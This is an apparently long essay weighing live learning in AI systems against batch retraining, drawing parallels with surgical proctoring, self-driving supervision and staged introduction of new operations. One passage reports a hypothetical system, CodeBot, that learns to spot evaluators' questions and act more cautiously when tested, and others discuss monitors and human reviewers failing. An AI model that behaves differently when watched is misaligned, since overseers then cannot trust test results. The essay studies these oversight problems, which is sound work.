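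A developer can learn the wrong lesson from users even when the system doesn't learn during live use. But updating in batches made rollback easier than it would have been after months of small daily changes, because OpenAI knew which version to restore.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early example of users corrupting a live learner. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes how Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and used people's replies to refine its conversation. Tay soon posted offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. However, Neowin reports that some of the hateful posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. Repeating words on command requires no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence against live learning than its fame suggests.

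### Whether live learning beats retraining

Many developers already retrain their systems regularly, and Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to learn. They count a system that triggers its own retraining as a continual learner. But they object that people usually decide when to retrain and what to change, which limits the system to what those people know. For safety, though, having people make that decision also gives them a chance to stop a bad update.

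How much live learning can add depends on how fast conditions change. If a system's performance falls by $d$ points a day and retraining every $T$ days fully restores it, the average shortfall is

$$\frac{dT}{2}$$

A system that loses 0.1 points a day and gets retrained every 30 days is on average 1.5 points below its best. Daily retraining cuts this gap to 0.05 points, so live learning could add almost nothing. Live learning has a clear advantage only when conditions change faster than developers can retrain and test.

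Ride-hailing is a good candidate, since supply and demand shift by the hour. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how Lyft made its matching of drivers to riders a true live learner. The system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Say the estimate is 225 dollars in Oakland at 7 a.m., and a driver there takes a 45-dollar trip to a part of San Francisco where the estimate is 200 dollars. Ignoring the discount for later earnings, the trip turned out to be worth 245 dollars, so the system raises the Oakland estimate by a fraction of the extra 20. In general, it applies the update

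$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimate for the driver's current place and time, $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the destination, $d$ is the length of the trip, $\gamma$ discounts later earnings and $\alpha$ sets how far each trip moves the estimate. Every few seconds, the system uses these estimates to choose the set of matches with the highest total value.

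Lyft ran a switchback test, turning the new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region in alternating blocks of time. It couldn't test the algorithm by giving it to half its users, because both halves would share the same drivers. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the blocks had to be longer than four hours, and Lyft discarded the data around each switch. The tests ran for weeks in cities across its network. Ride requests that Lyft couldn't match with a driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than 30 million dollars a year and introduced the algorithm everywhere in 2021.

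The test that Behdin and colleagues present as a success for live learning changed two things at once. Unlike the older algorithm, the new one took drivers' future earnings into account, and it also updated its estimates live. Other ride-hailing systems had already accounted for future earnings, using estimates that they calculated offline and left unchanged for, say, a week. A comparison with one of those would have shown how much the live updates added. They probably added something. In Miami, the estimates rose around New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and came back down within days, and a weekly update would have missed much of that.

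Cursor's results leave the same gap. Jackson and colleagues gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 and found that live training made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't compare the five-hour cycle with slower training on the same feedback. Cursor has also continued ordinary releases, and it credits the improvements in the later Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. These figures, like Lyft's, come from a company reporting on its own product, and companies have less reason to publish a trial that failed.

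Retraining doesn't always restore performance either. In ContinualDrive, Li and colleagues updated two self-driving planners with one type of traffic situation at a time. They tried four training methods on each planner and ran each method three times, with different random seeds or a different order of situations. When they compared the updated planners with the originals in a simulator, none of the methods had produced a measurable overall improvement.

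PlanTF, one of the planners, originally passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. Over 12 update runs, the updated versions failed 146 of the 384 cases that the original had passed (38%) and passed 56 of the 288 it had failed (19%). A developer could easily have released some of these versions anyway, because on a simpler test, which compares the planner's intended path with a recorded one, the updated PlanTF looked better than the original in 6 of the 12 runs. When it had to drive in the simulator, where its own decisions affected what happened next, it scored lower in all 12.

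These updates were offline and imitated recorded driving, so they don't show how a planner would fare if it learned from its own results on the road. The set of scenarios was also too small to detect modest improvements. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that more data from use will make a system better. Training on all the situations together avoided much of the damage but did not beat the original planners' driving scores.

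### Safety tests that expire

The usual safety argument for freezing a system is that testers can examine it thoroughly before release and its behaviour will then stay the same. Behdin and colleagues reply that drift makes frozen systems unsafe too unless people intervene, and that intervening carries its own risks. To "make adaptation safer than stagnation", they recommend continuous monitoring, repeated tests during use and a fallback policy that developers can activate if the learner misbehaves.

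This is a good argument against freezing a system forever, but developers rarely propose that. They usually plan to release another tested version. To show that live learning is safer than tested batch updates, its supporters would need evidence that its monitoring catches harmful changes at least as well as pre-release testing does, and Behdin and colleagues don't provide any.

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez explains why pre-release tests lose their value when a system keeps learning. In one hypothetical example, testers find that a system called CodeBot has little ability to exploit security flaws. CodeBot then picks up techniques from security researchers who use it for legitimate work, and six months later it is more dangerous than the test report indicates. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and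 behave more cautiously when it sees them. Barez presents no measurements of how fast test results go out of date.

Developers could test CodeBot more often, but if it learns from every interaction, it learns from the tests too. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend pausing learning at regular intervals to measure how the system behaves, which would avoid this problem. The number of tests is a harder problem. They accept that developers can retest a narrow system after each learning step, because its tasks are well defined. A general-purpose assistant that learns separately for each user would need separate tests for each user, on a huge range of tasks. Cursor avoids most of this work because all of Composer's users share one model, which the company runs through a set of coding tests before each release.

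Monitors can also go out of date as the system learns, since developers calibrate them on the version they release. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same problem for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, because many existing techniques assume a single, unchanging model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that small differences in what a system experiences could lead to very different behaviour. In some systems, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. A difference of 0.001 that doubles every day grows to about 1 in ten days, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only ten days. If learning systems behave like this, a developer could know exactly how a system learns and still be unable to predict its behaviour a few months ahead.

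A system could also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. Every copy in a test might settle into a harmless pattern while some copies in use settle into a harmful one. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not claim that current systems have either problem. They point out that a single example would prove that a system has one of these problems, but that ruling either out is much harder.

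ContinualDrive offers some related evidence, though it concerns the order of experience rather than tiny differences. Li and colleagues trained the planner Diffusion Planner on the same seven groups of driving data in different orders, using a method that adds small trainable parts to a frozen network. When a group labelled "stationary" came last, the planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. When that group came first, the planner finished at 0.776, because later training repaired most of the damage. With that order, a test only at the end of training would not have shown how badly the planner drove earlier.

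In the same experiments, mixing a small sample of the earlier data into each update prevented almost all of this damage when the stationary group came last, and the planner finished at 0.828. This method couldn't help when the stationary group came first, because the planner had no earlier groups to draw on.

Barez suggests requiring a system that learns in live use to stay within a measurable distance of the version testers examined, with an automatic retest if it goes further. He also suggests separating the parts of a system that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. He writes that neither idea is fully developed. The measure of distance would also need to cover behaviour, because a small change in weights can greatly change what a system does.

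### Learning in memory while the weights stay frozen

Storing notes is an option between freezing a system and changing its weights. *Learning on the Job*, published in July 2026 by the company that makes the memory system it tested, reports gains on tasks involving simulated bank customers. The model had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents and then make the correct changes to the bank's records.

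After each attempt, the model reflected on the conversation and saved a lesson. In one version of the test, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The lessons made little difference on the first attempt at each task. With corrections, the open-weight model Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 24.8% without memory and 39.7% with corrections.

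The models did not always keep what they had learned. When Mistral Large solved a task after learning from corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. When it learned from success and failure alone, it did so 88% of the time but solved fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its successes 83% of the time with corrections and 70% without any memory.

One model can also use notes written by another. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks when it read notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, compared with 17% when it built up its own. A company could therefore replace its model and keep the lessons. A wrong lesson would transfer just as easily, so the developers let models save notes only after a conversation had ended, and a model that had failed without receiving a correction could record only what to avoid.

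The results probably overstate what a real bank would see. The feedback was always correct, each condition ran only once, and the same tasks came back four times. Real customers give wrong or late feedback, and a note that helps the model solve one problem may mislead it on a similar one.

A system's behaviour can also change while its weights are frozen if it keeps notes in memory. A safety test of the model with an empty memory is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with six months of notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that memory can reinforce itself, for example when a note leads to behaviour that produces more notes of the same kind. Even so, notes are easier to inspect and correct than weights.

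### When to freeze, retrain or learn live

Freezing a system permanently makes sense when it has nothing left to learn, as in checkers, or when its job will end before conditions change much. Otherwise, whether it should keep learning depends mainly on how quickly conditions change, how soon errors become visible and whether anyone can undo them.

Batch updates suit systems whose mistakes can injure people, as long as conditions change slowly enough to leave time for testing. The tests must compare the new version with the one in service, looking at how many cases get worse as well as the average result. They must also measure the outcome that matters, or developers will approve updates like the failed PlanTF updates. Where a regulator is involved, a predetermined change control plan can define these tests in advance.

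Memory works well when the system lacks knowledge that can be written down, such as a bank's refund policy or how to use a new software library. It is less useful for skills that are difficult to put into words, such as judging how hard to brake. Someone also needs to check the stored notes, particularly if many users share them.

Live learning is easiest to defend for systems like Lyft's. Demand changes within hours, each trip soon shows whether an estimate was right, and a poor match wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Lyft could also return to its old algorithm at any time. Its developers let only a simple set of estimates update during use, because they considered a deep neural network too opaque for such an important part of the service.

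A surgical robot that updated itself after every operation would meet few of these conditions. Anatomy doesn't change from week to week, so waiting for a tested update would do little harm. A bile duct injury may not show until days after the operation, by which time the robot could have repeated the mistake on other patients. Statistical alarms could shorten that delay, but restoring the robot's earlier software would not repair the injuries.

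## Proctoring by an expert who can take over

An expert who is watching an operation may be able to stop the surgeon from cutting the wrong duct.

### Proctoring, teaching and review

Teaching gives a learner a skill, and much of it uses models, cadavers or video instead of patients. A proctor judges the learner on real cases. The same person often teaches and proctors, because an expert who stands beside a learner for a whole operation will usually give advice too. A reviewer assesses the operation afterwards from notes or a recording, which is too late to help that patient but can still keep the surgeon from operating alone on later patients.

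Proctors don't all have the same power to intervene. Some hospitals, particularly in the United States, use "proctor" for an expert who only observes and reports, and "preceptor" for one who can take over the instruments. Someone has to decide before the operation whether the expert can take over. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019) advises surgeons to agree with clinical leaders in advance on who will oversee a new technique and how they will report its results. The guide adds that few regulations cover new surgical techniques, so this agreement is especially important.

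In the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Learning from Invited Reviews*, 16 of 100 reviews raised concerns about how a hospital had introduced a new technique or technology. Hospitals tend to request these reviews when they are already worried about something, so the figure doesn't apply to hospitals in general.

### How England trained its bowel surgeons

In 2006, England's health authorities wanted all suitable bowel cancer patients to have the option of keyhole surgery, but only a minority of surgeons could offer it. The government suspended the guideline calling for this and set up a national training programme, Lapco, which ran until 2013. Hanna, Mackenzie and colleagues (2020) describe how it worked in *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery Outcomes Improved After National Training Program*.

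The trainees were already consultants, the most senior grade of hospital doctor, and specialised in bowel surgery. Each went to one of 11 centres to operate on real patients with an expert beside them. Training focused on removing parts of the left or right colon and excluded robotic surgery. The trainers took a course too, and trainees rated their teaching after each case.

After every operation, the trainer and the trainee separately scored how much help the trainee had needed with each of 13 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6 where 5 meant the trainee could perform the task independently. When both thought the trainee was ready to work alone, the trainee submitted videos of two operations. Two Lapco trainers who had not taught the trainee, and did not know whose videos they were, scored the videos from 1 to 4, with 3 as the standard for competence.

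Lapco encouraged this sign-off but couldn't require it, because each surgeon's own hospital decided what the surgeon could do afterwards. The video test was not a true stage gate, since a surgeon who failed it or never sent in a video could still return to their hospital and operate.

### What happened to Lapco's patients

The programme's 144 trainees performed 1,782 operations under supervision, and 0.5% of the patients died within 30 days. The only sign Hanna and colleagues found that early cases went worse than later ones was the rate of switching to open surgery, which fell from 5.9% at first to 3.0% after about 12 cases. Switching leaves the patient with a larger wound, but it is a safe response to a keyhole operation that is going badly.

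This suggests that the trainers protected patients from most of the harm of inexperience. However, the trainees averaged only about 12 supervised cases, and *Supervised training in laparoscopic colorectal surgery*, a thesis on the programme, puts the supervised learning curve at around 30 cases. So many surgeons probably left supervision while still improving.

*Supervised training of laparoscopic colorectal cancer resections* tests supervision more directly. It compared operations that one Lapco trainer in Portsmouth performed himself with operations that trainees performed under his supervision between 2006 and 2016. After matching similar patients, the study found that supervised training did not worsen short-term or long-term results. But the trainer presumably kept some of the hardest cases for himself, and matching can adjust only for recorded differences. The study also covers only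 one trainer, and other supervisors may be less careful.

Training without supervision seems to work less well. According to the review *Acquiring Advanced Laparoscopic Colectomy Skills*, surgeons who take a keyhole surgery course but no further training are three times as likely to run into complications.

To see how trainees did once they worked alone, Hanna and colleagues compared their operations in the three years before training with those in the three years after. They then subtracted the change among surgeons who had not joined Lapco, a method called difference-in-differences. Lapco surgeons went from using keyhole surgery in 12.8% of their operations to 50.6%, while the other surgeons went from 16.0% to 32.9%. The results for deaths within 30 days were less clear:

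| Operations | Lapco surgeons, before → after | Other surgeons, before → after | Difference between the changes, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole | 2.6% → 0.8% | 2.1% → 1.9% | −1.6 (−3.4 to −0.2) |
| Open | 3.0% → 2.1% | 3.0% → 2.1% | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.2) |
| All | 2.9% → 1.5% | 2.9% → 2.1% | −0.6 (−1.5 to 0.2) |

Hanna and colleagues conclude that Lapco reduced deaths. The keyhole figures support this, but the interval for all operations includes zero. The figures for all operations deserve more weight, because a surgeon who goes from doing one operation in eight by keyhole to one in two is using keyhole surgery on a different mix of patients, and this alone can change the keyhole death rate. The researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the part of the bowel removed, but had no data on patients' weight or previous surgery.

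A before-and-after study can't show what would have happened to the same surgeons without the programme. Subtracting the change among other surgeons removes trends that affected everyone, such as better anaesthesia, but not changes that affected only the Lapco group. Surgeons who volunteer for training may be the ones who would have improved anyway, although the two groups had similar trends beforehand. Hanna and colleagues add that other doctors may have sent Lapco surgeons more patients who suited keyhole surgery. They also left out the 36 of 144 trainees who had done fewer than five training cases, so the results don't cover everyone who enrolled.

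Surgeons who scored above about 3.1 on the video test later used keyhole surgery in 66% of their operations, compared with 44% for those who scored lower. This cut-off is close to the 3 that Lapco had chosen in advance. But how often surgeons use a technique reflects their confidence as much as their skill, and the study did not test whether low scorers harmed more patients.

Romania has copied the programme. *Increased Rate of MIS and Improved Outcomes in Colorectal Surgery* (2026) reports complications in 2.46% of supervised keyhole cases. In England, 17% of the keyhole patients Lapco surgeons treated after the programme had medical complications, so the Romanian figure probably reflects easier patients or a narrower definition of complications.

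### When the proctor misses the problem too

Dutch surgeons also used proctors when they introduced transanal total mesorectal excision, a new operation for rectal cancer. Surgeons remove the rectum and the surrounding fatty tissue by working upward through the anus as well as downward from the abdomen. This gives them a better view deep in a narrow pelvis, but the anatomy looks unfamiliar from below.

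*Structured training pathway and proctoring* (Veltcamp Helbach, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2019) describes strict entry rules for surgeons learning a new operation. Surgeons needed at least 50 keyhole rectal operations, experience of operating through the anus, and a hospital that expected to do at least 20 of the new operations a year. They took a two-day course, watched a live operation and practised on a cadaver. A proctor who had done more than 50 of the new operations then assisted with their first cases, normally five, and had to agree before they continued alone. Either side could ask for more supervised cases.

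Of the first 120 patients, ten at each of 12 hospitals, 6 had complications during surgery, and the removed tissue was complete or nearly complete in every case. Veltcamp Helbach and colleagues concluded that, by these measures, the programme had introduced the operation safely, but they warned that many patients had complications afterwards.

*Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation* (van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues, 2020) reports that cancer came back in the pelvis in 12 of the same 120 patients over a median follow-up of 22 months. In a comparison of 109 matched pairs, it came back in 8.3% of patients after the new operation and 1.8% after ordinary keyhole surgery.

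Four of the recurrences were among the 60 patients in the hospitals' first five cases, and eight were among the 60 in cases six to ten, which the surgeons did independently. Proctors may have prevented some of the harm, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.362). The later patients were also sicker, since 14 had a severe general illness, compared with 3 of the earlier ones. Even with a proctor, the recurrence rate was 6.7%, while two expert hospitals had reported 2%.

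A larger audit supports the idea that inexperience was responsible. Van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues (2021), in *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, studied 624 patients at six hospitals. They estimated that cancer returned within three years for 14.0% of patients among a hospital's first ten cases, 5.3% in cases 11 to 40 and 5.9% after that. If 5.9% is the long-run rate, a hospital's first ten cases included about 0.8 extra recurrences on average.

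The proctors may have missed the problem because nobody yet knew what to look for. Van Oostendorp and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that surgeons sometimes failed to seal the rectum fully, so that tumour cells escaped and the gas used to inflate the area scattered them around the pelvis. The organisers of an international trial of the operation have since told participating hospitals to add a second row of stitches and an extra wash.

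The recurrences also appeared too late to inform training, after a median of 16 months. A typical hospital took about 12 months to go from its first case to its tenth, so many surgeons had finished training, and their proctors had left, before the first cancer returned. Norway halted the operation nationally after similar recurrences.

The Dutch researchers recommend proctoring for more than ten cases, until independent assessors have judged videos of the surgeon's work. This would help if the harm comes from poor technique that an expert can recognise, but it would help less with a danger that experts haven't discovered.

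Some new operations do less harm to their early patients. *Local recurrence of robot-assisted total mesorectal excision* found three-year recurrence rates of 4.9% in hospitals' first ten robotic cases, 6.6% in cases 11 to 40 and 5.0% after that. The first group had only 70 patients, so a modest early excess could have gone undetected. Early robotic patients may have done better because the robot changes the surgeon's instruments more than the route to the tumour.

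### A learning algorithm with a mentor

In computer science, Plaut and colleagues have modeled a similar arrangement mathematically. In each of a series of cases, a learner either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor shows the learner what they would do, and the learner does it. The learner gets no other feedback. This is a theory of live learning, and the paper reports no trial on a deployed system.

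Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $y_t$ in case $x_t$, provided that no catastrophe has happened before. If $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action in the same case, the learner's regret after $T$ cases is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here regret measures the gap between the learner and the mentor, who need not be the best possible expert. The formula multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each case because the learner has to get through all of them. Suppose one learner is certain to get through its first case and certain to fail its second, while another has a 50% chance of getting through each. Adding the chances gives both learners 1. Multiplying them gives the first learner 0 and the second 0.25, which are their actual chances of getting through both cases.

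Plaut and colleagues first prove that asking for help is not always enough to prevent catastrophe. If the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of cases, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own correct action, and knowing the answer for one section doesn't help determine the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million cases, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the cases will fall in sections it has never asked about. It can only guess between two actions in those cases, so it gets about 450,000 of them wrong. In the construction, with the simplest choice of constants, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000 mistakes, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe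 falls to about 1 in 77,000.

They then show that a learner can do much better under two main assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn, such as "switch to open surgery when bleeding exceeds a certain amount". For some families, the cases must also be varied enough that they don't keep landing on the hardest points. The other assumption, called local generalisation, is that an action the mentor recommends in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case:

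$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two cases multiplied by a constant $L$. If the cases are close, applying the mentor's answer for one to the other adds little risk.

The algorithm keeps a set of possible rules and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor on randomly chosen cases. In each new case, it picks an action from these rules and checks whether the mentor has ever recommended that action in a similar case. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Mistakes are infrequent because of the random checks, and the comparison with past cases limits the harm from each one. As the planned number of cases grows, both the total regret and the share of cases that need the mentor approach zero.

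They approach zero slowly, however. The guaranteed limit on questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of cases and $n$ is the number of features that describe each case. Ignoring constants, a million cases would need up to 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten, and a surgeon considers far more than ten things about a patient.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to situations where an action affects which cases come next and the learner must both perform well and avoid catastrophe. They write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure the similarity between cases perfectly. They suggest that starting the learner with existing data could greatly reduce how many questions it asks.

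### The trainee who doesn't know to ask

Suppose a trainee is removing a gallbladder from a patient whose main bile duct lies where the small duct usually is. The case looks ordinary to the trainee. In the model's terms, the true distance from earlier cases is large, but the trainee judges it to be small and so cuts without asking for help.

The algorithm avoids this mistake only because Plaut and colleagues assume that it can recognise an unfamiliar case. Proctoring in the operating theatre doesn't depend on that assumption, because the proctor can step in without being asked. This is the main practical advantage of having the proctor watch rather than wait on call. After sign-off, the surgeon must recognise unusual cases alone, so sign-off should test that ability as well as technique.

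The Dutch recurrences show another limit. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor also lets tumour cells escape, the learner can copy the mentor perfectly and still harm patients.

Other researchers have varied the model. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain about the consequences of its plans. The paper proves that the agent's own plans won't trigger certain kinds of event before a mentor does, but no version of the method can run on a computer yet. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing without penalty. This works if the agent starts with some familiar cases where acting is safe. If every case is unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn. A recommender system can often do nothing without penalty, but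 a surgeon halfway through an operation can't simply stop.

### Human supervisors in self-driving cars

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car ran experimental software, which developers of such cars usually update in batches. An operator sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time by steering or braking.

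According to Smart Cities Dive, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking system was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

The operator was watching a video on a phone and didn't see Herzberg in time. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also attributes the crash to Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. The operator had been driving for only about 19 minutes, so the lapse happened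 without a long, exhausting shift.

Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. A second crew member might have noticed both the phone and the pedestrian.

The operator's task was very different from a Lapco trainer's. The trainer watched a surgeon who regularly needed help, and the trainer also had to score 13 tasks afterwards, so he or she always had something to do. The supervisor of a car that drives well for hours has almost nothing to do, and then has perhaps two seconds to react when something goes wrong. As the system improves, supervising it becomes duller, and the supervisor gets less practice at taking over.

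Robotaxi companies have since tried different arrangements. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could tell the car to stop, but had no steering wheel or brake pedal. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee on board. Waymo's driverless cars can ask remote staff for advice when a situation is unclear, but the car still does the driving.

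To judge how well such monitors work, a company would have to record every intervention and estimate, usually by simulation, what the car would have done without it. Crash counts alone aren't enough, because a low count might mean that the monitors prevented many crashes or that the car rarely needed them.

### How errors get past a reviewer

Many AI systems leave more time for review than a car does, because a person can check each decision before it takes effect. Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions a day with an error rate of $e$, and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors. The number that get through is

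$$N e (1-c)$$

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day with a 2% error rate, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the system makes 20 errors a day and the reviewer misses 2. At 30 seconds per decision, the review takes a little over eight hours a day.

Now suppose the system learns until its error rate is 1%, and the company uses it for 10,000 decisions a day. It makes 100 errors a day, and if the reviewer still caught 90% of them, 10 would get through. But the same reviewer now has three seconds per decision and rarely sees an error. If the catch rate falls to 60%, 40 errors get through each day, twenty times as many as before, even though the system's error rate has halved. To let only 2 through, the reviewer would have to catch 98%.

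A system that is still learning in use can make this worse if it treats a lack of correction as approval. It then treats each of the 40 missed errors as an example of a correct decision and learns to repeat the error.

Hiring a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. If two reviewers each caught 90% of errors independently, only 1% would get through. In practice, they tend to miss the same difficult cases, and each may relax because the other is checking.

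These numbers support a common objection to human oversight, that reviewers eventually approve whatever the system proposes. Companies can respond in several ways, each of which solves part of the problem.

A company can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. If that is too low, the company can reduce the reviewer's workload or assign a different reviewer. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the company must remove any that the reviewer misses before they do harm. In surgery, the company can plant errors only in recordings and simulations.

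They can also review a random sample more carefully. A reviewer who spends a minute on each decision could check 500 of the 10,000 in a working day. The sample would contain about five errors a day, enough over a week or two to show whether the error rate is rising. About 95 errors a day would still get through, so sampling measures harm but does little to prevent it.

The remaining option is to have the system ask for help when it is uncertain, as in Plaut and colleagues' model. Suppose it flags 500 decisions a day, including 80 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of those 80 will stop 72, so 28 errors get through, compared with 40 for the overworked reviewer. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, which could have triggered a request for help, although a distracted operator would have had five seconds at most to look up, understand and brake.

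Developers can test whether a system holds back when it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, pairs tasks in which the agent should act with tasks in which it should not, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. Developers would have to repeat the test on a system that keeps learning in use, because it could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In the example, 20 errors a day come from decisions that the system treated as safe, like the trainee's cut, so no reviewer sees them. A company could look for them by having a reviewer also check 100 random unflagged decisions each day. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors they check would find about one of these every five days.

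## Staged introduction and what each stage can prove

Close review takes experts' time, so hospitals and companies want to loosen it as a learner improves. Under staged introduction, they start with a few people and tight supervision. They widen use or loosen supervision only after the learner has shown a required result, called a stage gate.

### The IDEAL stages for new operations

McCulloch, Altman and colleagues (2009) set out the IDEAL framework in *No surgical innovation without evaluation*. It has four stages, with the second split in two:

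| Stage | Patients and surgeons | What surgeons report | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | One or a few patients, very few surgeons | What they did, why, and how it turned out, including failures | The operation is possible and looks safe enough to repeat |
| 2a. Development | A small number of selected patients, a few surgeons | Every patient in order, with each change to the technique and the reason for it | The technique has largely stopped changing |
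| 2b. Exploration | Many patients, many surgeons | Results from all hospitals on agreed measures, including learning curves | Surgeons agree on what the operation is, who should have it and how to test it |
| 3. Assessment | Patients in a trial, preferably a randomised one | A comparison with the established treatment | The new operation does well enough for general use |
| 4. Long-term study | Anyone suitable | Rare and late harms, usually through a registry | No further stage |

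Reporting every patient in order stops surgeons from publishing only their good results. It also lets readers check whether complications fell after a particular change in technique. The trial comes late so that it tests an operation whose technique is no longer changing.

A system that learns live would have trouble getting past the development stage, because its behaviour keeps changing. A trial could still test the learning method as a whole, as Lyft's switchback test did. The result would apply to the method, though any single version might do better or worse.

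IDEAL is advice that surgeons can ignore. In a 2018 review of papers that cited the framework, Khachane and colleagues found that its use was growing but that studies often followed its recommendations only in part. Nobody appears to have compared injuries or deaths between patients whose surgeons followed IDEAL and other patients. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because teams that follow a voluntary framework are probably more careful in other ways.

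A gate can also open before the harm appears. In the Dutch programme for transanal rectal surgery, the early results were good, and any gate based on them would have opened before most of the recurrences appeared.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is a guideline for reporting the first small studies in which AI systems advise clinicians on real patients. A system can score well on stored records and still fail in a clinic, because doctors may misread its advice, ignore it, or follow it when it is wrong. The guideline's 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones cover, among other things, who used the system, whether they followed its advice, what errors occurred and whether users got better with practice. If developers changed the system during the study, researchers should report when and why, and whether the results then changed.

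DECIDE-AI covers only how studies are reported, so it sets no pass mark or minimum number of patients. Vasey and colleagues chose its items by consulting experts, which doesn't show that following the items prevents harm.

### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose a gate requires 250 cases without a serious injury. If each case carries the same risk $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

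$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the chance that a learner dangerous enough to seriously harm 1 person in 200 passes the gate by luck.

| Clean cases required | 95% upper bound on the risk | Chance that the dangerous learner gets through |
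|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Showing that one surgeon's risk of bile duct injury is no higher than an experienced surgeon's 0.17% would take almost 1,800 gallbladder operations without such an injury, but members of the Southern Surgeons Club had done an average of 160 each. A gate for individual surgeons therefore can't test for bile duct injuries directly and has to use a more common warning sign, such as cutting before identifying the duct, which an assessor can see on video.

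The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any injury, and that later cases will resemble the earlier ones. If a surgeon starts with the easiest patients, a record without injuries is weak evidence about the harder ones.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside a state rule so a company can test an AI product. Its first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each. The chatbot can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

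The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Doctronic's developers adjust the system themselves. No system in Utah's pilots is known to learn by itself from live use, so the evidence from Utah concerns systems that their developers update.

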